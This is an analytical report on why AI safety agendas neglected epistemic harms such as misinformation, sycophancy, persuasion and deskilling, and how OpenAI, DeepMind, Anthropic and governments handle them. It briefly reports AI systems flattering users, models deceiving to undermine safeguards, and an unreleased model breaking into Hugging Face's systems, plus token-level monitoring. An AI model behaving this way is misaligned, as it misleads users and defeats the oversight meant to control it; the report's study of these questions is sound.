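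The publication counts include no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction across the four years. One, from 2023, proposed a way for a system to learn when to suggest that users take a break. The other, from 2025, called for regulating highly personalized AI content to prevent "digital heroin".

Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern in the technical reports and other documents that developers released with seven families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They checked by hand whether each matching word in these documents had the relevant meaning. They could not do that for thousands of conference papers, so there they replaced many of the general words in their list with more specific phrases, such as "child abuse" for "child".

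Chalkidis and Søgaard's search method reduces false matches but probably misses relevant papers. Their published terms for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". The title of Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, contains none of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they care about the general trend rather than precise numbers, and the trend would hold even if they had missed many papers. If they had missed nine relevant papers for every one they found, the total would still be only about 100, or roughly half of 1 percent of the year's output.

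Their result for information hazards is harder to interpret because the category combines words such as "factual" and "truthful" with "misinformation" and "fake news". It therefore groups research on making models answer more trivia questions correctly with research on why people believe rumors. At technical conferences, much of this research is probably of the first kind, since researchers can test a model's accuracy without recruiting participants. A high count for information hazards is good evidence that AI researchers care whether models produce false statements, but weak evidence that they study how those statements affect readers.

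### One harm under several headings

The word lists also show where different researchers place the same subject. The table gives the heading each study used for a term related to epistemic harm, or for a close variant of that term.

| Subject | Roytburg and Miller | Strauss and colleagues | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Ethics | Misinformation | Information hazards |
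| Truthfulness | Safety | Not listed | Information hazards |
| Sycophancy | Not listed | Behavioral risks | Not listed |
| Persuasion | Not listed | Behavioral risks | Not listed |
| Overreliance | Not listed | Not listed | Addiction |
| Deskilling | Not listed | Not listed | Deskilling |
| Convergence | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Roytburg and Miller treat misinformation as an ethics topic but truthfulness, honesty and deception by AI as safety topics. Two graduate researchers, one with expertise in each field, reviewed the topic lists, so the placement reflects more than one person's judgment. Under this division, a paper on whether a chatbot's falsehoods mislead people could count as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on the words in its abstract.

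Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar split by a different method. They read titles and abstracts and built a list of risks for each field. Emotional overreliance and AI-driven polarization are on the ethics list, while sycophancy is on the safety list. A user may come to rely on a chatbot because it flatters her, so a cause and its effect can be on different lists.

None of the three word lists has a heading for convergence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a related theme among the papers that engage with or integrate the other field, the concern that many AI systems could fail together even if each is safe by itself. It was the rarest of their 15 themes, with six papers. Most of these probably concern technical failures or collusion between systems rather than people's opinions becoming more alike, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the theme in those technical terms.

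Three groups of researchers who set out to map AI's risks did not include a search term for convergence, so their counts cannot establish that nobody studies it.

### Research outside the samples

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers at technical conferences and checked FAccT separately. Roytburg and Miller also used conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined ethics conferences with work from the safety community. None of these samples includes CHI or the journals where communication researchers and psychologists publish.

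Strauss and colleagues drew their sample from OpenAlex, a database that covers journals in every discipline, and did not limit it to particular venues. The sample could include an article from a communication journal, but only if the title or abstract mentioned a term such as "language model" and at least one author worked at one of the eleven institutions.

The omission matters because much of the best evidence on epistemic harms comes from outside these samples. Jakesch and colleagues presented their experiment with opinionated writing assistants at CHI, and Lee and colleagues presented their survey on critical thinking there too. The study of skill loss among Polish doctors came from medicine. Even a thorough count of NeurIPS papers would miss all three.

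Pooling conferences also hides what the smaller ones study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025, of which 76.5 percent come from machine learning conferences and only 2.5 percent from ethics and society conferences. If a tenth of the ethics and society papers dealt with overreliance and no other papers did, the topic would make up 0.25 percent of the total and look neglected, even though one community was studying it intensively.

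Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of 61 AI research papers on misinformation in a little over five years. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues, who searched far more broadly, counted about 55 times as many in research in general for 2023 alone. Even allowing for the broader search, the smaller number doesn't show that few people study misinformation.

Research on human thinking does not have a similar body of work outside technical conferences. The ten papers at those conferences certainly undercount the world's research on the subject, but few studies published elsewhere have followed people's judgment over months of AI use. The effect of regular use on judgment, the topic most clearly missing from AI conferences, is therefore thinly covered outside them too.

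## Were epistemic harms left out because other fields already had them?

Existing work in other fields was probably a minor reason why technical safety agendas left out epistemic harms. Some funders and effective altruists said that AI's social harms were less neglected than its catastrophic ones, but they usually cared more about how severe a harm could be. Safety researchers also worked on cybersecurity and biological threats, although both already had large research fields.

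### What funders and career advisers said

The clearest statement from a funder comes from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which became one of the largest supporters of AI safety. The foundation chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* divided the risks into misuse, accidents, and changes that follow from the widespread use of AI. Karnofsky expected the foundation to focus less on changes from widespread use because he thought they would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and do less extreme damage, and because he thought they were "somewhat less neglected than the other risks".

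Here a funder makes the claimed-territory argument himself, a month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. But Karnofsky listed neglectedness last and qualified it with "somewhat". His examples were lost jobs and inequality, not damage to people's beliefs. He also called the ranking tentative and said it could easily change.

His reasoning could have reached Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written under the foundation's old name, lists both as scientific advisers. On social issues such as job losses, though, the report says only that the foundation had "not examined closely" what AI might do. It does not claim that anyone else was already covering the subject.

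A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum considers work on unemployment, bias and misinformation highly valuable, but expects these problems to be less neglected than existential risk because they are nearer and easier to see. The comment was written too late to have influenced the early agendas, since it mentions a book from 2020. The commenter also believes that existential risk matters far more than AI's other effects, which would make misinformation a lower priority even if nobody were studying it.

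80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, screened problems for severity before considering how neglected they were. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the organization became interested in existential risks and then asked which of them were the biggest and most neglected. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its profile of AI, measures neglectedness by the money spent on "the worst risks", around $50 million in 2020. This procedure excludes an ordinary epistemic harm as not severe enough before anyone checks who else is working on it.

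AI safety's tiny size also affected these comparisons, because any problem that a few university departments studied looked crowded next to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organizations concerned with advanced AI, each had a budget of about $1 million in 2015.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda on human extinction, published a more systematic comparison later that year. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten existing research areas. One score was for how much an area could help prevent extinction or something comparably bad. Others were for how neglected it had been in 2015, how neglected it was in 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". These are six of the ten areas, scored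 out of 10:

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness (coping with situations unlike the training data) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how agents make decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

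Critch thought fairness was mostly no longer neglected by 2020 because so many people were excited about it. He still gave it 6 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 3 for agent foundations, the most neglected area on his list. He also hoped that more people who worried about extinction would learn about fairness, whereas someone who believed in leaving busy fields alone would have advised safety researchers to stay away.

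Critch rated fairness and accountability so highly because of what he called governance demands, meaning public pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid something. A company can easily dismiss a demand as technically impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily once researchers have published methods that work. His examples are that AI should be fair, should not lead to human extinction, and should not "degrade civic integrity". Degrading civic integrity is close to an epistemic harm, but misinformation research is not among the ten areas he scored.

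The scores also show how much neglectedness depends on what one is looking for. Critch considered fairness research popular but thought fairness research aimed at the safety of society as a whole was still "quite neglected". He gave human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020 but said he would have given it a 3 based only on the size of the field. He raised the score because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it.

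### How Christiano and Shah replied

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, suspected that most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of how large various risks were. He wrote that an argument about the relative size of those risks would be the main thing that could change his own mind. Another commenter defended Critch's preferred research as relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he was trying to understand why anyone would think it was much more important "even before considering neglectedness".

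Christiano did support a division of labor, but for a different reason. He thought that improving institutions such as the legal system was among the most important things anyone could do, but that this work would mostly not look like AI research and that computer scientists were probably not the best people to do it. His argument is about who has the right skills, so unlike the explanation that other fields had already claimed the topic, it doesn't depend on anyone already working on institutions.

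In 2020 Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda, replied that alignment methods could help meet governance demands. He expected most of these demands to require companies to give their systems some loosely defined property, such as fairness. Researchers would work out which behaviors have the property, train the system to behave that way, and use robustness research to make sure it continued to do so in unfamiliar situations. Shah thought that within a decade alignment methods could ensure that language systems "almost never deceive people into thinking they are human".

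In reply to another reader, Critch wrote that society would probably need rules to stop AI systems from using people's data to deceive or manipulate them. In these exchanges, he, Christiano and Shah argued about how large the risks were and which methods would help. None of them proposed leaving deception or manipulation to another field on the grounds that it was already being studied there.

### The rival explanations

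The agendas suggest two other reasons for leaving out epistemic harms. Some covered only harms severe enough to threaten humanity, and the 2016 agenda assumed that systems which just give advice can do little damage.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and existential-risk thinking. They argue that people who expect a catastrophe from an autonomous AI see the model as the source of danger, so they examine it before release and pay less attention to what happens when customers use it. In their account, this outlook spread from AI companies to universities through research centers such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They add that the companies with the best data on how people use AI have the least incentive to publish research on the harm it does. They argue this in a short discussion and do not test it.

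Chalkidis and Søgaard give several reasons of their own, which they say rest heavily on their perception:

- Difficulty of measurement. A violent image is easy to recognize, and researchers have built datasets for training programs to detect toxic language. Damage to someone's thinking may take many conversations to show up, and researchers who need to publish tend to choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
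- Company incentives. Customers want a chatbot that is accurate and doesn't insult them, so companies work on falsehoods and hate speech. They have little reason to encourage people to use their products less.
- Regulation. Companies can face fines or suspensions for discrimination and illegal content, so they deal with those first.
- Industry influence on academia. Companies have the money, computing power and much of the talent, and university researchers tend to follow their lead.

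Several of these could be true together. They still have different implications for which topics safety researchers should have taken up, and when.

### Cybersecurity and biosecurity

AI safety researchers took up cybersecurity and biosecurity even though other fields already studied both. Cybersecurity is a large industry with its own conferences, and governments have studied epidemics and biological weapons for generations. Prior work in other fields therefore doesn't by itself explain why safety researchers left out epistemic harms.

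AI safety research at first left cybersecurity to other fields. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* endorsed work on security but set it aside, as it did with fairness. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* included cyberdefense. Dan Hendrycks, its first author, explained in the Alignment Newsletter that software vulnerabilities could let powerful AI models spread, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that cybersecurity and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have received more attention over the last two years in the documents AI companies release with their models. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed engineered pandemics among its core problems.

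Funders were interested even earlier. In a 2015 report, Coefficient Giving warned that governments or others might use advanced AI as a weapon or for social control, and that cyberattacks could become a military or terrorist risk. It judged these dangers potentially as important as losing control of an AI system, but noted that the organizations most active on AI risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had not made them a major focus. The foundation was asking whether AI safety organizations, rather than security experts, were working on these dangers. By that standard, nearly every epistemic harm would have counted as neglected.

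A defender of the claimed-territory explanation could weaken it to fit these cases by saying that safety researchers avoid other fields' topics unless they can find a catastrophic part that the other field has neglected. This describes their approach to cybersecurity quite well. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI*, for example, concentrates on stolen models and on employees who might betray an AI company or make a serious mistake, and leaves out ordinary computer crime.

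The weaker version also fits how epistemic harms entered the agendas, mostly as possible contributors to a catastrophe. Hendrycks, for example, wanted AI to help decision-makers so that they would not rely on "unreliable gut reactions during a time of crisis". But severity provides nearly all of the explanation in this version, since anyone selecting topics purely by how catastrophic they could be would have chosen the same ones.

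### Crowded topics, empty topics and timing

Topics that were crowded but still made it into the agendas can help us separate the effect of severity from that of other fields' prior claims. In retrospective scores for 2015, Critch rated robustness as less neglected than fairness (5 against 7), yet the 2016 agenda made robustness one of its five main problems and set fairness aside. By 2020, he thought preference learning was hardly neglected at all, partly because advertisers had always needed it. Safety researchers had nevertheless made it one of their central topics, and Amodei, Christiano and Shah all co-wrote papers on it. These ratings are one man's opinion, but if they are even roughly right, these topics were not kept off the agendas because many other researchers already worked on them.

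Almost nobody at the main AI conferences was studying how chatbots affect people's skills. That should have attracted researchers looking for neglected problems, but few took it up. They may have left overreliance to HCI researchers and aviation psychologists, who had studied it for decades, though no field was clearly responsible for studying the long-term effects of using a chatbot every day. The neglect is better explained by either the harm seeming less severe than others or the difficulty of measuring it.

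The timing is also evidence against the idea that safety researchers left epistemic harms to misinformation research. As that field grew after 2016, safety researchers' agendas covered epistemic harms more, not less. Researchers concerned with AI's long-term future became more interested too. *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI*, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, names "epistemics" as one of five areas in which AI could have lasting effects. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) proposed laws against "bad persuasion" and ways to reduce the use of AI to talk people into false beliefs.

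These later writers did use neglectedness, but only to choose projects within the subject. *What's important in AI for epistemics* advises people to avoid problems that industry already has strong incentives to solve. In 2021, Hendrycks similarly passed over a general call for interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, and chose specific problems that he considered more tractable and more neglected, including making models honest. Neglectedness was thus sometimes a reason to include an epistemic topic in an agenda.

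### How well the company explanations fit

If company incentives explain the gap, universities should have filled it. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, universities partly did so for misinformation, but they studied behavioral risks such as flattery and persuasion as rarely as companies did. Industry influence on academia doesn't easily explain this, because it should also have held back university research on misinformation. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, although researchers often move between them.

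Regulation explains the attention to discrimination and illegal content better than it explains the attention to factual accuracy. Chatbot companies have worked hard on accuracy, which Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute to the need for customers' trust rather than to legal duties. Explanations based on pressures on companies also fit what companies publish better than they fit the research agendas. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are university professors, and their 2015 agenda discussed unemployment, autonomous weapons and surveillance, none of which makes the industry look good. It is hard to see why commercial pressure would have made them omit only epistemic harms.

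Difficulty of measurement better explains which harms were left out. Someone can test a chatbot for flattery in an afternoon, while testing for loss of skill takes months. Consistent with this, flattery appears in DeepMind's agenda as an example of misalignment, while loss of skill is almost absent from technical conferences. But difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 agenda discussed extinction at length, and nobody can measure that in advance.

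The assumption that advice is harmless fits the early agendas, but it does not explain why the 2025 agenda still left out most epistemic harms. Shah and colleagues thought that a system that only talks could be dangerous, but they excluded harms they considered not severe enough.

### Could the deference have been tacit?

A defender of the claimed-territory explanation can reply that people seldom write down why they ignored a subject. An engineer who writes a book about bridges does not explain why she left out traffic law, because she knows that lawyers deal with it and it never occurs to her to include it. Safety researchers might have ignored misinformation in the same way.

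This is a good reply, and Karnofsky's post shows that people close to the 2016 agenda were thinking along similar lines. But the agenda named neighboring subjects that it left to others, such as fairness, so it is odd that it mentions neither misinformation research nor HCI. Research on online misinformation had barely begun then, and deferring to HCI would have required seeing flattery or overreliance as a problem that somebody ought to solve. The omission may simply have been an oversight.

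A paper whose authors left epistemic harms to other fields without saying so looks the same as one whose authors never considered them, so other evidence would have to distinguish the two. Early drafts might contain a passage on persuasion with a note that psychologists were already studying it. Foundations could open their files on rejected proposals, which might show that reviewers turned down work on epistemic harms because other funders supported it. Interviewers could ask authors how they chose their topics, before mentioning the hypothesis, since people readily agree with a flattering account of their past decisions.

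A sharp fall in funding for misinformation research would provide another test. Safety researchers who had been relying on that field should then start to discuss taking over some of its work, while those who had left the subject out because it was not catastrophic enough would have no reason to change their plans.

Funders' categories may also have led safety researchers to leave out epistemic harms, which would look like deference to other fields. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the foundation's description of its grant program, says that "harmful societal effects" could reach catastrophic levels. It offers to support both technical research to reduce the risk of accidents and strategic and policy work to prepare society for major advances. A computer scientist who wanted to study how chatbots affect their users' judgment would not have fitted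 neatly into either category, even if nobody else was doing the work.

### Which explanations fit which harms

Other fields' prior work best explains how AI safety research treated bias, which the 2016 agenda explicitly set aside as a separate subject. Most discrimination is not an epistemic harm, but setting bias aside may have also led AI safety researchers to leave out the epistemic injustices that fairness researchers study, such as chatbots that give people worse information in certain languages.

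From about 2020, one plausible reason safety researchers left out how rumors spread and affect readers is that a large field already studied this. They still addressed falsehood itself, since the 2021 agenda covered it and accuracy became a common topic at technical conferences.

The severity of the potential harm best explains which kinds of persuasion the agendas cover. The foundation's 2015 report already raised concerns about an advanced AI's social influence, and DeepMind's agenda covers persuasion by people who want to do serious harm. Neither covers gentler persuasion by a company's own assistant, and commercial incentives may have contributed to this omission in DeepMind's case.

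Safety researchers seem to have left flattery out at first because hardly anyone expected conversation to be dangerous. They took it up later as a fault in training that they could easily demonstrate. There is no sign that they ever regarded it as another field's problem.

Overreliance and loss of skill were probably left out because they develop slowly, are hard to measure and are rarely catastrophic. For companies, another likely reason is that these harms come with heavy use of their products. HCI researchers had a legitimate claim to overreliance as a topic, but the agendas contain no evidence that anyone left it to them for that reason.

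Convergence is the hardest case to explain because so few people wrote about it. Even the researchers who counted papers on AI's risks included no search term for it, so it seems more likely to have been overlooked than left to other fields.

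## Who is responsible for these harms in companies and governments?

Judging by their public documents, neither the leading AI companies nor the governments that oversee them have put anyone in charge of epistemic harms as a whole. Persuasion has received the most attention. OpenAI stopped tracking it as a potential catastrophic risk in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began tracking it as one that September. The European Union expects developers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation, while the United States has closed offices and ended grants that dealt with misinformation.

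### When persuasion ranked with weapons

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In the first edition, OpenAI (2023) tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

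OpenAI argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The company therefore defined most of its levels by comparing the model with human persuaders:

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why OpenAI chose this level |
|---|---|---|
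| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like typical human writing or conversation | Campaigns and scammers would gain a large, very cheap workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

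OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below in every area once its safeguards were in place. If the model still scored critical, the company would stop developing it.

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and the upper ones would have been hard to apply. No experiment can compare a chatbot with the leader of a national movement, for example. The levels also measured only how well a model persuades when somebody wants it to, so a chatbot could score low while flattering its users or letting their skills decay. But OpenAI gave one epistemic harm, persuasion, the same standing as biological weapons, and a bad result could delay a product.

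### Why OpenAI moved persuasion

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced this framework with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead assigns persuasion to usage rules that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

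OpenAI said it would now track a capability only if the risk met five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm with the tools available in about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or seriously injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which one it failed.

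Severity is the criterion that persuasion is most likely to fail. A model that could swing a national election would have scored high in 2023. Under the new definition, it would count only if someone could trace mass casualties or enormous losses to the result. Persuasion may also fail the last criterion, because opinions usually change slowly and people can change them back. This argument is weaker for a model at the old critical level, because people who have been thoroughly convinced see no reason to change their opinions back.

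OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the main list, but put them on a second list of capabilities that need more research. Persuasion is on neither list, though parts of the 2023 persuasion category remain elsewhere in the framework. That category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access). In 2025 OpenAI listed deception among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards, and social engineering as something a model might need during a long cyberattack. The framework therefore no longer covers how a model might sway the public, though it still covers how one might fool the people guarding a system.

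OpenAI also gave a reason that resembles the claimed-territory explanation. It wrote that many of the problems with AI persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". This comes closer to assigning the subject to others than anything in the researchers' agendas, but OpenAI assigned it to lawmakers and industry partners and did not mention misinformation researchers. Its examples were C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where images and videos come from, and bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Such labels can expose a fake photograph, but they don't help a person who already knows that she is talking to ChatGPT.

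### Critics and a defender

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said it ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous to a child or to someone living under an authoritarian government even if most adults could resist it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

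Bogen's worry had some basis. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, and medium was the highest level at which the company had allowed a release. But when OpenAI took persuasion off the list, it also abolished that limit for every area, and it may now release high-risk models if it considers the safeguards sufficient. Keeping persuasion on the list would have required OpenAI to run a test, write down its safeguards and have an internal committee review them, but would not by itself have stopped a product's release.

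Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". A safety researcher outside the company, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, also defended the change. He thought terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion. He also thought the risk was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than the risk of a model helping with a chemical attack.

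His best point is that persuasion can help as well as harm. Nobody wants a model that cannot persuade, since the same skill talks people out of conspiracy theories. His argument that persuasion is difficult to test is weaker, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how far several models shifted people's beliefs. It is harder to decide how large a shift would be a catastrophe. Terms of service can deter a campaign consultant who might lose his account, but they do not restrain OpenAI, which can train a model that flatters without breaking them.

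### Rules without a threshold

The Model Spec can address OpenAI's own conduct. In early 2025 it included a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this among the rules that rank above any instruction from developers or users. That October, OpenAI (2025) also ruled out using its models for large-scale manipulation.

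A year later, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, one of them human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, its models should be open about what they do not know and help users make their own decisions. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes a new example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics say about the decision, without quietly slanting its answer to suit the user.

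These rules cover much more than the 2023 framework did, including flattery and ordinary conversations in which nobody is spreading propaganda. That makes the Model Spec better suited to addressing system-level epistemic harms. But it describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. It also sets no failure rate above which OpenAI must keep a model off the market.

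### The revision of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. It had found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes both events as background to the announcement.

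OpenAI's announcement did not restore persuasion to its Preparedness Framework. The changes listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level. The rewritten version could restore persuasion, but OpenAI has given no sign that it plans to do so.

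OpenAI responded to cybersecurity risk, which had stayed on the list, by pausing about two weeks of training and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The framework would not require a comparable response to an unusually persuasive model. OpenAI can still act without a threshold. It withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update two weeks after removing persuasion from the framework, but the update had already reached the public.

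The list also seems to affect who works on what. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. These are the three areas on the 2025 list. OpenAI did not mention a leader for persuasion, though it presumably has people working on that elsewhere.

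### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, so that severe harm could reasonably be expected. DeepMind's researchers test for this by having some participants talk to a model while others read ordinary information, then comparing the two groups' beliefs and behavior. If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to review the model's safeguards before release and protect it against theft.

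OpenAI and DeepMind both limit their frameworks to severe harm, yet they reached opposite conclusions about persuasion. This may be partly because OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths and dollars, while DeepMind's wording leaves more room for judgment. DeepMind's threshold also follows its researchers' 2025 agenda, which treats persuasion as something bad actors do. The threshold would not apply to a Google assistant that flattered an ordinary customer.

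Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the capability was not yet understood well enough for it to make commitments. Earlier that year, it had published an experiment comparing arguments by successive Claude models with arguments by people. Like OpenAI, Anthropic bans influence operations in its usage rules. In its constitution for Claude, it also tells the model not to manipulate people and to respect their ability to reason for themselves. As thezvi notes, this constitution emphasizes character, while OpenAI relies on rules of action.

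| Company | What it tests | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | How persuasive a model is compared with people | High | No release until safeguards lower the risk to medium |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Persuasion studies outside the framework | None | Model Spec, usage rules, misuse investigations |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Changes in belief and behavior after talking to a model | Severe harm from large, systematic changes | Review of safeguards before release, protection against theft |
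| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Persuasion studies outside the policy | None | Usage rules and, later, the constitution |

In each case, the company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

### Two European laws

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must always examine the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and cyberattacks.

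The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behavior through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The targets may be large populations or people who make important decisions. A company has to evaluate its model for this risk, compare the result with limits it set beforehand, add safeguards if necessary and report to the Commission's AI Office.

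During the drafting of the code, some members of the European Parliament complained that testing for disinformation and threats to democracy had become voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The final code only partly addresses this complaint, because it requires companies to test for manipulation but gives them more discretion over other dangers to democracy.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for European regulators, even though its own safety framework no longer requires this. The public may learn little from these assessments, because the companies do not have to publish their full reports. The code describes harmful manipulation as "strategic", a word that fits a propaganda campaign much better than a chatbot that flatters people because it was trained on user ratings that rewarded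 flattery.

The older Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess each year what effects they have, including on elections, public debate and users' well-being. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. That access would help both misinformation and HCI researchers, who cannot see what happens inside a company's product.

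The AI Act places duties on whoever develops the model, while the Digital Services Act places them on whoever runs the service. If a developer builds its model into a large platform, regulators will normally presume that the platform's risk assessment also satisfies the AI Act, unless the model creates serious risks that the assessment does not cover. This avoids duplicate work, but the assessment then has to cover harms from the model's training as well as from users' posts.

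The older law is hard to apply to chatbots because legislators wrote it for services that spread other people's content or search for it. In late 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search function, well above the limit, and the Commission began to consider whether the law's strictest duties should apply. A user who asks ChatGPT for medical advice may be using its search function in one message and not in the next.

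### The British institute's narrower remit

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's remit now repeats the old boundary between safety and fairness research.

Persuasion remained on the safety side of that boundary. The institute still has researchers who study human influence, including manipulation and emotional dependence. They have helped run some of the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. They can publish what they find and advise companies, but the institute has no legal power to block a model.

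Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, does have legal powers over online services, but the Online Safety Act directs them mainly at illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom therefore has little basis for acting when a chatbot confidently gives an adult false but legal medical advice, and the institute studies the problem only if it looks like a security risk.

### Cuts in the United States

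American agencies used to fund research on misinformation and trace foreign propaganda, but the Trump administration ended much of this work in 2025. In February, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. On April 16, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the successor to the Global Engagement Center. The original center had tracked foreign propaganda with about 120 employees and a budget of about $61 million until its legal authority expired in December 2024.

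Two days later, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, announced that it was ending grants that did not match its priorities, including those for misinformation research. By the government's count, the first round ended 402 grants worth $233 million. Many of these grants concerned diversity, so misinformation research lost only part of that sum. In January 2026, the administration announced that it was leaving 66 international bodies, including a center in Helsinki that studies disinformation and other covert threats.

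The administration's main reason was freedom of speech. In an executive order on his first day in office, President Trump accused the previous government of using the fight against misinformation as a pretext for pressing platforms to suppress lawful opinions. The NSF said it would not support research that others could use to restrict Americans' speech and promote a preferred narrative. Rubio said the State Department's office had cost more than $50 million a year and helped silence Americans. The Justice Department said it had more pressing priorities and wanted to prevent abuses by prosecutors.

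The complaint had some basis. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. The Global Engagement Center had also funded an organization that rated news sites for advertisers and judged some conservative American ones risky. The Supreme Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law, because it ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

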